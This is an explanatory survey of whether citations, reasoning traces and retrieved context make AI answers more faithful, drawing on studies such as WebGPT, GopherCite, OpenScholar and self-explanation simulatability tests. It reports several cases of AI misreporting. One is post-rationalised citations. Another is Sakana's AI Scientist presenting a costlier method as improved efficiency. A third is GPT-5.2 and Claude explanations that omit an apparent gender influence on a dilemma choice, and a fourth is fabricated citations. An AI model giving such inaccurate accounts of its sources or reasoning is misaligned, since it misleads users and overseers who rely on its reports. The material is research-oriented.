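# Citations, explanations and added context in AI answers, and whether they make the answers more faithful

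## What is added to an AI answer, and what "faithful" can mean

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Their answers increasingly come with links to web pages, quotations, a written explanation, a record of intermediate reasoning, or documents that the system fetched before answering. Developers add these because a model can produce a fluent but false statement (a "hallucination"), and a reader who has only the answer often cannot tell that it is false. Supporters say the additions make answers more faithful, but "faithful" has several meanings, and an answer can meet one without meeting another.

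### How a model answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes how probable each possible next token is, given all the text so far, then adds one and repeats. The text it starts from, called the context, consists of the question, the developer's instructions and any supplied documents. The computation uses billions of numerical parameters, whose values come from training on a very large body of text. The parameters hold much of what that text contained, but nobody can look up a fact in them directly. A model's trained-in knowledge, which research papers call parametric memory, is what it can state from training alone.

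A model asked for the capital of Germany will answer "Berlin" whether or not its context includes an encyclopaedia article on Germany. When the article is included, the answer alone doesn't show whether it came from the article or from the model's parameters. Much of the trouble with citations comes from this uncertainty.

A model's trained-in knowledge stops growing when training ends. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* that this knowledge can be incomplete, wrong or out of date, and that it cannot include a client's files or yesterday's news. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches documents that match the question and places them in the context before the model answers.

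Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the term in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of at most 100 words. A retriever turned each passage, and each incoming question, into a vector (a list of numbers) and picked the passages whose vectors best matched the question's. A generator, a language model called BART, then took the question joined to a passage and wrote an answer. In one version of the system, the probability of an answer was roughly

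P(answer | question) ≈ Σ P(passage | question) × P(answer | question, passage)

with the sum running over the retrieved passages. An answer scored well when it was likely given the passages that the retriever ranked highest.

Current systems have more steps. Before a question arrives, an indexing stage splits the documents into chunks and stores them for search. When a question comes in, the system may rewrite it or break it into parts. It then searches, re-ranks the results and puts the best ones into the context. The pipeline in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) ends by instructing the model to answer from that material and cite a source for each claim. In such a system, the model generates the citations as it does the rest of the answer, so they can be wrong in the same ways. Tang and colleagues also distinguish fixed pipelines, in which a designer sets the order of the steps, from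 agents, in which the model decides as it runs whether to search, what to search for and how often.

A system that retrieves documents can still draw on knowledge from its training. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a set of real user questions. When no retrieved passage contained the right answer, the system still gave it 11.8% of the time. A system that could only copy from passages would have scored zero on these questions. Some of the answers may have drawn on clues in the passages, so the figure does not measure memory alone. The same paper gives clearer evidence from a case where the system wrote the title *The Sun Also Rises*. One retrieved document strongly influenced the start of the title but had little effect on the rest, and BART could finish the title without any documents once it had the opening words. A single phrase can therefore come partly from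 a document and partly from training, so a footnote can make its origin look simpler than it is.

### Three kinds of addition

Links, quotations and matches in training data give provenance, meaning that they point to text outside the answer. How a system attaches a link affects whether the link is faithful. Some systems write the answer first and then search for supporting pages. Others fetch documents, write an answer and then run a separate search for something to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, regard both kinds of citation as unfaithful by design, because a search that runs after the answer is written cannot reveal what shaped it. A system can also prompt the model to write citations along with the answer, and these may reflect real use of the documents but are not guaranteed to.

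*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds stretches of an answer from one of the Allen Institute for AI's open models that occur word for word in the model's training data. For one model, that data is some 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about four and a half seconds. If the phrase "was built for the 1962 World Fair" appears in an answer about the Space Needle, the reader can open training documents with the same words and judge how reliable they look. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a match as a cause of the answer or as evidence for it.

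Explanations give reasons for an answer. Many models write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and some products show the reader a summary of the trace instead. A model can also write a justification afterwards, when someone asks for one. All of these are self-explanations, meaning accounts a model gives of its own answer. A trace can influence the answer because it becomes part of the text from which the model generates it, though it may have little bearing on the answer in practice. A justification written afterwards cannot have influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues also count citations written along with the answer as self-explanations, because they amount to a claim about where the information came from.

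Structured context is the documents, database records or knowledge graph that a system receives before it answers. A knowledge graph stores facts as labelled links between things. Microsoft's GraphRAG, one of the systems that Tang and colleagues review, extracts entities and relations from documents, groups them, summarises the groups and answers from the summaries and the links. Other systems fit documents to an ontology, a hand-written scheme of the types of things in a field and the relations between them. Tang and colleagues attribute the popularity of ontologies in companies to "reliability and faithfulness", but note that people must write the scheme and rewrite it as the field changes. The reader may never see any of this material unless the system also cites it.

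### True, supported, produced by the source, convincing

Whether a source supports an answer depends only on the source's content, not on whether the answer is true. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) count a statement as supported if an ordinary reader would agree that it holds "according to" the source. A Wikipedia paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his first solo album supports the statement that he was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to do the subtraction. They deliberately leave the truth of the source out of the test and assume that whoever builds the system will choose trustworthy sources.

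An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false if the source is wrong. Suppose a supplied document gives Bonn as the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Bonn" and cites it. The answer is faithful because the document supports it and the model took it from the document, but the capital is Berlin. An out-of-date staff handbook would cause the same problem in a company's assistant, where the mistake would be harder to spot.

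Supporting a claim is also different from influencing the model to make it. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) found that two research communities use "attribution" to mean different things. Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports the output, while contributive attribution identifies training data that influenced the model to produce it. A page can support a claim without having influenced it, and methods for tracing influence can flag training texts whose content is unrelated to the answer. The same distinction applies to documents in the model's context. In the strict sense, a citation is faithful when the document both supports the claim and influenced the model in making it.

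*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard account for explanations. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led to the model's output, and plausible if people find it convincing. To show why the difference matters, Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it gives the judge confidence in reasons that played no part in the prediction.

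Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations. A person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would not need the explanation, so such grades measure plausibility. They also show that an explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted words and would do better at their task, even though the highlights would not show what the model had relied on. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against classing explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so it is more practical to ask whether it is faithful enough for the use at hand.

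### The capital of Germany, four ways

Wallat and colleagues use the question "What is the capital of Germany?" to show how citations can differ. In all four of their cases, the model learned the right answer in training and gives it. In three, the retrieved documents include one that names Berlin as the capital and another that mentions only that Bonn is no longer the capital.

A citation is faithful when the model takes the answer from the Berlin document and cites that document. In a citation of related text, the model uses and cites the Bonn document, which does not state that Berlin is the capital. A citation is correct but unfaithful when the model answers from trained-in knowledge and then attaches the Berlin document because it matches the answer. This is called post-rationalisation, and it looks the same on the page as a faithful citation. In the remaining case, the retrieved text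 names Bonn as the capital, the model answers "Berlin" anyway, and the citation is incorrect.

| Case | Is the answer true? | Does the cited text support it? | Did the cited text influence it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful citation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Citation of related text | Yes | No | Yes |
| Correct but unfaithful citation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Incorrect citation | Yes | No | Presumably not |
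| "Bonn", taken from a false document | No | Yes | Yes |

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions. The cited document must be among those the model retrieved, it must support the claim, and it must have had a causal effect on the claim. A claim here is the whole proposition, which may be longer than the words beside the citation mark. In an answer about penguins, the mark may follow the single word "tallest", while the claim is that the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin. A reader can check support by opening the document, but can't see from the answer whether the document had a causal effect, and Wallat and colleagues concede that no single test for this exists.

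Post-rationalisation hardly matters when the claim is true, the cited page supports it, and the question is as simple as naming a capital city. It matters more in medicine or law, where documents are long, checking takes expertise, and people rely on the source's reputation. Someone who accepts a dosage because the system cites a respected journal assumes that the article shaped the answer. If the model answered from what it learned in training, it might have given the same dosage even if the article had reported a different one. The problem is not rare. Wallat and colleagues report up to 57% unfaithful citations in one set of trials on a single model, and Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, put the figure at about one in seven on Wikipedia-based questions.

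### One word, several scores

Published "faithfulness" figures often measure different things. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), faithfulness is a score for how well the fetched text supports an answer. The average was 0.778 when the system left the question unchanged and 0.645 when it split the question into parts. *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) uses "source faithfulness" for adherence to three programming textbooks. Across 90 questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, the median was 0% for models without retrieval and between 22% and 40% for ordinary RAG systems. A score of zero means the explanation did not rest on the textbooks, though its programming advice may still have worked.

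Even when applied only to explanations, "faithful" has no settled meaning. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning* (2026) includes a metric that treats an explanation as faithful if it is reliable and rooted in the context. Part of the score depends on whether the explanation contains enough information to answer questions drawn from it, so a coherent, self-contained explanation could score well on that part regardless of how the model produced the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, and acknowledges that the available tests are indirect and can reach different conclusions. A high score on one of these measures is not evidence of a high score on another.

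### Four views and four questions

Advocates of citation want answers to include sources, because a reader can check a claim against a page without knowing anything about the model. Advocates of self-explanation hold that models can usefully explain their own answers, and that a reasoning trace may show steps that a link would not. Others would measure what influenced an answer instead of asking the model to report it. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) defines a piece of text as influencing a model if removing it would substantially change what the model generates. The most sceptical view is that added explanation mostly persuades, making wrong answers more believable as well as right ones.

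These views differ on four factual questions. Do supplied documents change the answer, and if so, do they improve it? Do cited pages support the claims attached to them? Do the stated reasons match what produced the answer? Do readers who see these additions get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, or do they only become more likely to believe both?

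## The view that answers should carry sources a reader can check

The argument for citing sources is that a reader who can open them does not have to trust the model. An explanation or a reasoning trace does not remove the need for trust, because the same model wrote it, and a reader who doubts the answer has as much reason to doubt the explanation.

On this view, a cited source must support the answer (source support), but the model need not have drawn the answer from it (citation faithfulness). Scholars already cite this way. A historian who already knows the date of a treaty will look up a standard work to cite in the footnote. Her readers don't mind that she learned the date elsewhere, because the footnote lets them confirm it. Likewise, on this view, a model that answers "Berlin" from its training and then attaches an encyclopaedia article on Germany has done what a careful author does.

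The comparison is too generous to the model in one respect. A historian who found a different date in the standard work would look into it, but a system that searches for a page to fit a finished sentence may pass over pages that disagree until it finds one that agrees. The reader gets a source that does support the claim, but no assurance that anyone weighed the evidence against it.

Citations also make answers easier to grade, which matters when developers train models on people's ratings. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) point out in *WebGPT* that it is hard to judge whether an arbitrary claim is true, since the claim may be technical, subjective or vague. Judging whether a given passage supports the claim is much easier. Clear instructions for that task are also easier to write, so raters agree more often.

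The case for checkable sources depends on the sources supporting the claims and on readers checking them. A citation doesn't guarantee either. Readers who don't open the link may feel reassured by it, but they are still trusting the model. Auditors can compare the claims with the cited pages, and researchers can count how often people open the links.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

WebGPT was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that could use a text-only web browser. It issued commands to search Bing, follow a link, scroll, or quote an extract from the current page. The browser saved each extract as a reference, with the page's title and domain. When browsing ended, the model received the question and the saved references and wrote its answer.

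Nakano and colleagues first had people answer questions in the same browser, and trained the model to imitate about 6,000 of these demonstrations. Most of the questions came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Raters then compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the researchers used these comparisons to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer raters would prefer. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one with the highest predicted score.

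Raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' answers 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Reddit answers rarely have citations, so the researchers removed WebGPT's before that comparison to make it fair. The 69% figure is therefore not evidence for citations.

A few months later, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) described DeepMind's GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters trained to write a short claim, the title of a page from Google Search, and a quotation from that page. Once the model began a quotation, the software allowed only tokens that continued an exact passage from a retrieved document, so the model could not misquote. Without this restriction, the model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time after its first round of training.

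Raters judged whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it. They were told that a supporting quotation had to convince them, without further information, that the whole answer was true. GopherCite passed both tests on 80% of 115 factual questions and 67% of 121 ELI5 questions. Human-written answers with paragraphs chosen by annotators passed on 83.5% of the factual questions, a difference within the margin of error. When GopherCite declined the roughly 30% of questions on which its reward model gave the lowest scores, its pass rates on the rest rose to about 90% for factual questions and 80% for ELI5. Much of the 80% pass rate on the full set of factual questions came from showing raters the best of 64 answers. The same model passed only 50% of the time when they saw its first answer.

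Many of GopherCite's supported answers were false when Menick and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to invite common misconceptions. Raters found 59% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, the system answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan. The requirement to quote a source contributed to this mistake, because few pages state that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, and the system would have had nothing to quote for a correct answer.

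A quotation can also be accurate but misleading. The reward model for GopherCite, the system built by Menick and colleagues, received only the selected extract, so it could not penalise a quotation that the next paragraph contradicted. Nakano and colleagues warn that their own training rewards references that raters will find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. Both groups suggest training a model to look for opposing evidence as well. Menick and colleagues also say that their method does not guarantee that the quotation was the model's reason for the claim.

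### Three ways to attach a source

A model with no access to documents often cites works that do not exist. Asai, He and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenScholar* that GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model, fabricated 78–90% of its citations when they asked it for recent scientific literature. Connecting the model to a search system largely solves this problem, since the system can limit citations to documents it has found. The timing of the search determines what else a citation can guarantee.

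A system can write an answer from trained-in knowledge first, then search for a page to support each claim. These citations cannot be faithful in the strict sense, because the system did not use the pages to write the answer. But the pages are real, and the system can flag or remove any claim for which it finds no supporting page.

Finding a page on the right topic is easier than finding one that supports the claim. Many search systems compare vectors, and two texts about the same things will have similar vectors even if they disagree. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a search for "Treatment X reduces symptom Y", which can return papers that mention X and Y whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. The system therefore also needs to check whether the page supports the claim. Menick and colleagues tested a baseline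 without this check. They took correct answers and the right Wikipedia article for each, and picked the sentence whose wording was closest to the question and answer. Only 51% of these pairs of answer and sentence passed the raters' tests, compared with 83.5% when annotators had chosen a whole paragraph.

Some systems retrieve documents, write an answer that those documents may well shape, and then search again in a separate step to choose or correct the citations. *CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) describes a commercial system that compares each citation with the retrieved articles, using keywords, similarity of meaning or a small language model. It reports a relative improvement of 15.46% in the product's overall accuracy metrics.

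A checker that replaces citations can make them more useful but less faithful. Suppose the model took a figure from one report, and the checker replaces the link with one to a second report that states the figure more clearly. A reader can now confirm the figure more easily, but the citation no longer shows where the model got it.

When a model retrieves documents and cites them while writing, it generates each citation mark as part of the sentence, and software can block marks that point to documents outside its context. Any document it cites could then have influenced the claim, but the model could also have made the claim from memory and then cited a document that matched it, which is called post-rationalisation.

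The order of writing makes a difference too. GopherCite wrote the claim before the quotation, so the probability of its output was

P(answer, quotation | question, documents) = P(answer | question, documents) × P(quotation | answer, question, documents)

The first factor does not contain the quotation. The page may have influenced the answer, but the choice of quotation came after the answer and so could not have influenced it. WebGPT instead collected its quotations first and then wrote the answer with them in view, which gives the sources a better chance to shape the answer.

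### Citing while writing compared with citing afterwards

In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on four datasets, using the small open model Llama-3.1-8B for almost every method. Their post-hoc group includes any method that adds or checks citations after the model writes a draft, whether or not the model had documents while drafting.

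"Citation correctness" measures how well a system's citations match the reference citations in each dataset. It combines precision (the share of the system's citations that are in the reference list) with recall (the share of the list that the system cited). The score is only a proxy for whether the sources support the claims, because a page that supports a claim but is missing from the list counts as an error. "Coverage" is meant to show how much of the reference list appears in the response. This is nearly the definition of recall, but the two scores often differ widely, which makes coverage harder to interpret.

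The fairest comparison is between the two basic retrieval methods, which differ mainly in when they add the citations.

| Dataset | Correctness, citing while writing | Correctness, citing afterwards | Coverage, citing while writing | Coverage, citing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 32% | 34% | 34% | 62% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 17% | 9% | 58% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28% | 27% | 80% | 81% |
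| FEVER (checking factual claims) | 77% | 67% | 70% | 75% |

Citing after writing gave higher coverage on all four datasets, and citing while writing gave higher correctness on three, though both differences were tiny on REASONS. Among the more elaborate methods, the trade-off was much sharper on FEVER, where the system that cited while writing reached 94% correctness and 27% coverage, and the one that cited afterwards reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage. On ALCE, the elaborate method that cited afterwards scored about twice as high as the other on both measures, so there was no trade-off.

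On ALCE, the post-hoc method with no retrieval scored 88% for correctness, with perfect precision, far above every method that could search. This result is hard to believe and contradicts Saxena and colleagues' general conclusion that retrieval improves citations the most, which is a reason to give the ALCE results less weight.

Two library specialists also rated 100 responses for each pairing of method and dataset. They judged every claim properly backed in 78% of responses with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written along the way. Their ratings measure source support more directly than the automatic score does. The specialists also found citations that were made up or referred to works outside the reference collection in 37% of the first group and 41% of the second. These averages mix strong methods with weak ones, some of which had no search at all, and a small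 model's results may not carry over to the much larger models now in use.

Saxena and colleagues recommend post-hoc citation with retrieval for high-stakes work, and citing while writing where precision matters most, as in strict fact-checking. This is reasonable advice for a reader who only wants to confirm claims. But post-hoc citation, which they recommend for medicine and law, reveals the least about where an answer came from.

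### OpenScholar and the scientific literature

The best peer-reviewed evidence for this view comes from OpenScholar, a system that answers questions about research. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built it with the University of Washington, and *Nature* published the work in February 2026. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) describes the aim as "verifiable citations", so that scientists can work faster without giving up trust.

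OpenScholar draws on 45 million open-access papers, split into blocks of 250 words. It retrieves and ranks passages, then writes a draft with citations to particular passages. The model then writes up to three comments on its draft, for example that it covers only one kind of experiment, and searches again if a comment requires more material. After revising, it checks that each claim that needs a citation has adequate support and adds any missing citations, so some citations are added only after the text is written. Because the same model writes and checks the answer, it may repeat its own misreadings.

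Asai and colleagues tested OpenScholar on a new benchmark of 2,967 questions written by experts in computer science, physics, neuroscience and biomedicine. They report that its citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. In a separate test, 16 scientists compared its answers with 108 answers written by doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who had spent about an hour on each. The scientists preferred OpenScholar's answers 51% of the time when it ran on a small model trained for the task, and 70% of the time when it ran on GPT-4o. They preferred answers from GPT-4o without retrieval 32% of the time.

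These results show that a system can supply sources for difficult material at close to an expert's standard, which is most of what the first condition requires. They provide less evidence about what the citations did for readers, because Asai and colleagues attribute the scientists' preference largely to broader coverage and better organisation, which a reader can appreciate without opening the papers. The study also compared a system that can search with GPT-4o, which could not, and many assistants now search. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers stress that such systems cannot fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature.

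### From whole pages to single claims

Few people will search a forty-page report to check one figure, even if an answer links to it. Menick and colleagues made this point about LaMDA, a Google system that showed only a web address, so readers had to find the evidence themselves. With an interface that returns the exact passage, as GopherCite did, the reader has only a few lines to check but sees less of the surrounding text, which may qualify or contradict the passage.

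Some claims have no single passage that supports them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would take a list of every president's occupations to support. Other claims combine several findings, and the reader needs to see how they fit together. Such claims are normal in the long reports that "deep research" agents write after searching and reading for some time.

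Rasheed and colleagues propose that every key claim in such a report should link to its evidence, with links that show conflicts as well as support. They start from PROV, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for recording how something came about. PROV describes entities (such as a dataset), activities (such as the program run that produced it) and agents (the person or software responsible). A PROV record can show that an agent fetched a paper and ran a script, but not which sentence of the report the paper supports.

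To fill the gap, they would have the agent build a graph as it works. The graph contains sources, reasoning steps and claims, joined by labelled links such as "supports" and "contradicts". Each "supports" link also carries a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly one item implies the other. They define four measures:

- Provenance coverage = claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims
- Provenance soundness = citations whose source implies the claim strongly enough ÷ all citations
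- Contradiction transparency = conflicts between sources that the system reports ÷ all conflicts between its sources
- Audit effort = the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

Rasheed and colleagues devised an example to explain the measures. In it, an agent reads four sources on whether retrieval makes answers more accurate and writes three claims. A conventional report scores 0.33 for coverage, 0.25 for soundness and 0 for contradiction transparency, because two of the sources conflict with its claims and it mentions neither conflict. With the graph, all three scores are 1. Because the example is only an illustration, it is not evidence that a working system would do as well.

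They also describe a real failure that such links might have exposed. The AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana AI, set out to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network. Its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, but accuracy rose, and the system presented the result in its paper as improved training efficiency. Independent evaluators had to spend hours in the code and logs to work out what had happened. A "contradicts" link from the computation and time measurements to the efficiency claim would have shown the problem to the first reader.

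Rasheed and colleagues expect the objection that graphs take too many resources to build, and reply that checking a report by hand can take more resources than producing it. Accuracy is a harder problem, because someone has to decide whether a source supports or contradicts a claim, and if a model decides, its errors go into the graph. The measure of contradiction transparency also requires a full list of the conflicts among the sources, which nobody has for a new question. And since the model writes the reasoning steps, they are self-explanations. A graph could score perfectly for coverage and soundness even if the model chose its claims before finding the evidence. That would not trouble an advocate of checkable sources, who would care more about the fourth measure, because a reader with five minutes will not check a claim that takes an expert twenty minutes to check.

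## The view that models can usefully explain their own answers

A cited page lets a reader check a claim, but it doesn't help the reader anticipate how the model will answer a slightly different question. Suppose a hospital uses a model to screen patients for heart disease, and the model reports that a 45-year-old man probably doesn't have it. His doctor may want to know whether the model would have answered differently if he were 65. She can't learn that from a medical article, because the question is about the model, but she might learn it from an explanation that names age as the deciding factor.

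Defenders of self-explanations hold that an explanation is faithful to the degree that it lets an observer predict what the model will do on similar inputs. It doesn't have to describe the model's calculations, just as a judge's written opinion doesn't have to describe what happened in her brain. Lawyers use the opinion to predict how she will rule in the next case, and it is useful to them if those predictions are right.

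This definition is useful in practice because researchers seldom know the true cause of a model's answer and so cannot compare an explanation with it directly. They can, however, ask the model a second question and check whether the explanation correctly predicted its answer. A prediction can come true for the wrong reason, so a correct prediction supports, but does not prove, the claim that the stated reason determined the original answer.

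### Predicting the answer to a changed question

Researchers call this property counterfactual simulatability. The observer simulates the model on a counterfactual input, a changed version of the original question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) set out the idea for language models. A person reads a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and forms a picture of how the model decides. A good explanation is general, meaning the picture covers questions the person hasn't seen, and precise, meaning the picture matches what the model does.

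*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) illustrates the idea with a model that answers "yes" when asked whether dolphins swim, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would expect it to say that starfish swim too. If it answers "no" about starfish, the explanation has misled the reader about the model, even though the answer about dolphins was correct.

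An observer can often guess the second answer without any explanation, so Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured how much the explanation improves the observer's predictions. They wanted an alternative to tests that plant a hidden cue in a question and check whether the explanation mentions it. Newer models follow such cues less often, so those tests have fewer cases to detect.

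### How the test works

One of their examples concerns staff turnover, and the test runs as follows:

1. A model reads a description of a saleswoman aged 31 to 40 with a degree, an entry-level job, a low salary and at most two years at the company. GPT-5.2 answered that she would probably leave soon, and explained that her short time there was the strongest risk.
2. The researchers choose a second record that differs in one or two details. In this case, the employee has a postgraduate degree and has been at the company for three to five years.
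3. A different model, called the predictor, sees both descriptions and GPT-5.2's first answer, and predicts GPT-5.2's second answer.
4. The predictor makes the same prediction with GPT-5.2's explanation in view.
5. GPT-5.2 answers the second question, which settles whether each prediction was right.

GPT-5.2 answered that the second employee would stay. All five predictors that Mayne and colleagues used predicted this correctly when they could see the model's explanation.

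Over many such pairs, the researchers compute the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% of the time with them, the gain is 0.09 out of a possible 0.30, so NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The predictor makes 30% fewer errors with the explanations, counting any new errors they cause. A score of 100% means perfect prediction, zero means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations make predictions worse.

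The choice of second question matters. Mayne and colleagues took their second questions from existing datasets because invented changes can produce impossible cases. When they applied an earlier method that alters one detail at a time, it produced a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause after 40. The second question also has to stay close to the first. Suppose a model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea by comparing their weights. An observer can't use that explanation to predict whether the model will say that a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, because it doesn't include the weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

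### What the explanations added

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six of the datasets are tables of facts about people, which the researchers turned into short descriptions. These six datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income and bank marketing. The seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. Every question had two possible answers.

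Explanations improved predictions about all 18 models, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. The table shows six of these models, with accuracy averaged over the five predictors. The last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong when shown the explanation.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
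| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

An NSG of about a third corresponds to about ten more correct predictions per hundred. This is a real benefit, but a predictor given an explanation was still wrong almost one time in five.

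Very small models explained themselves poorly. Among the larger ones, size had no consistent effect, and giving a model more time to reason made little difference. The subject of the questions mattered more. Average NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions but only 6.0% on the self-driving dilemmas, where the explanations of several small and mid-sized models made predictions less accurate. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on those dilemmas.

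Explanations helped partly by correcting the predictors' tendency to overestimate how often the model would change its answer. When the model kept its answer, the three weaker predictors wrongly predicted a change 30–39% of the time without an explanation and 15–20% of the time with one. Explanations might reduce these errors simply by making the first answer seem well founded, whether or not they name the model's real criteria. The two stronger predictors had less of this tendency and gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. By the NSG formula, explanations removed just under a quarter of the stronger predictors' errors and about a third of the others'.

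NSG doesn't measure whether the model's answers are true. On the six datasets with known outcomes, no model averaged more than 68% correct. An explanation can help a doctor predict the answers of a model that is often wrong about heart disease, which is useful if she wants to know when to ignore the model.

### Whether models know something about themselves that others don't

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They excluded predictors from the same family as the model that wrote the explanation, in case explanations are more useful to models in the same family.

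The staff turnover example shows why it could matter which model wrote an explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered that the first employee would leave, but its explanation emphasised her low pay and junior job for someone of her age and education. Claude gave the same answer about the second employee, whereas GPT-5.2 changed its answer. When the researchers swapped the two models' explanations, all five predictors were wrong about both models.

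Across the whole test, self-explanations did better than the substitutes in every model family, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points of NSG for Gemma 3 (35.0% against 33.2%) to 4.3 for GPT-5 (35.9% against 31.7%), with differences calculated before rounding. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. A model might get this advantage by reading its own reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models don't write one, so the researchers also suggest a form of introspection.

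In the same figures, roughly nine-tenths of the benefit remained after the swap. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore information that another capable model could supply, such as which facts about an employee usually matter. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found a similar but weaker pattern with reading-comprehension questions. Step-by-step reasoning from the model Llama 3 raised a predictor's exact-match accuracy by 24.0 points on Llama 3's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points on other models' answers.

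The remaining tenth does seem to be specific to the model, but it could have a source other than introspection. If training has left GPT-5.2 with a tendency to treat short tenure as a warning sign, that tendency will shape both its answers and its explanations, so the two will match even if the model can't observe how it reached a particular answer. The substitute explanations also came from models that were justifying their own answers and had never studied the model they stood in for. An outsider who had seen hundreds of GPT-5.2's answers might explain them just as well. Mayne and colleagues conclude that self-explanations contain information that nobody could derive from a model's inputs and outputs, but their test can't show this.

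*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the outside model a fairer chance. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on the same 23,944 examples of how changes to a prompt affected Qwen's behaviour. If Qwen had access to information about itself that Llama lacked, it should have predicted its own behaviour better than Llama did. It didn't, and Llama had no such advantage when the researchers reversed the roles. The result isn't conclusive, because an earlier study with the same two models found a self-prediction advantage in a narrower task, and Karvonen and colleagues tested yes-or-no predictions rather than written explanations. The case for using self-explanations doesn't depend on introspection, because an explanation that improves predictions is useful to the reader wherever the information came from.

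### Explanations that pointed the wrong way

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong when given it. This happened in about 5–15% of cases, depending on the model. The definition doesn't require that the predictors would have been right without the explanation, so the count may include some questions that were hard to predict anyway.

In the clearest example, from the self-driving dilemmas, a car with failed brakes could continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who were crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that both options would kill four people and that holding course is generally preferable to swerving into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that continuing would kill the women and swerving would kill the men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus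 4.5 also appealed to a principle of inaction in the first case and swerved in the second.

A reader who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second choice wrongly. In both versions the men died and the women lived, which suggests that gender influenced the choice, although neither model's explanation mentioned it. One pair of answers can't establish this, because a model may answer the same question differently another time.

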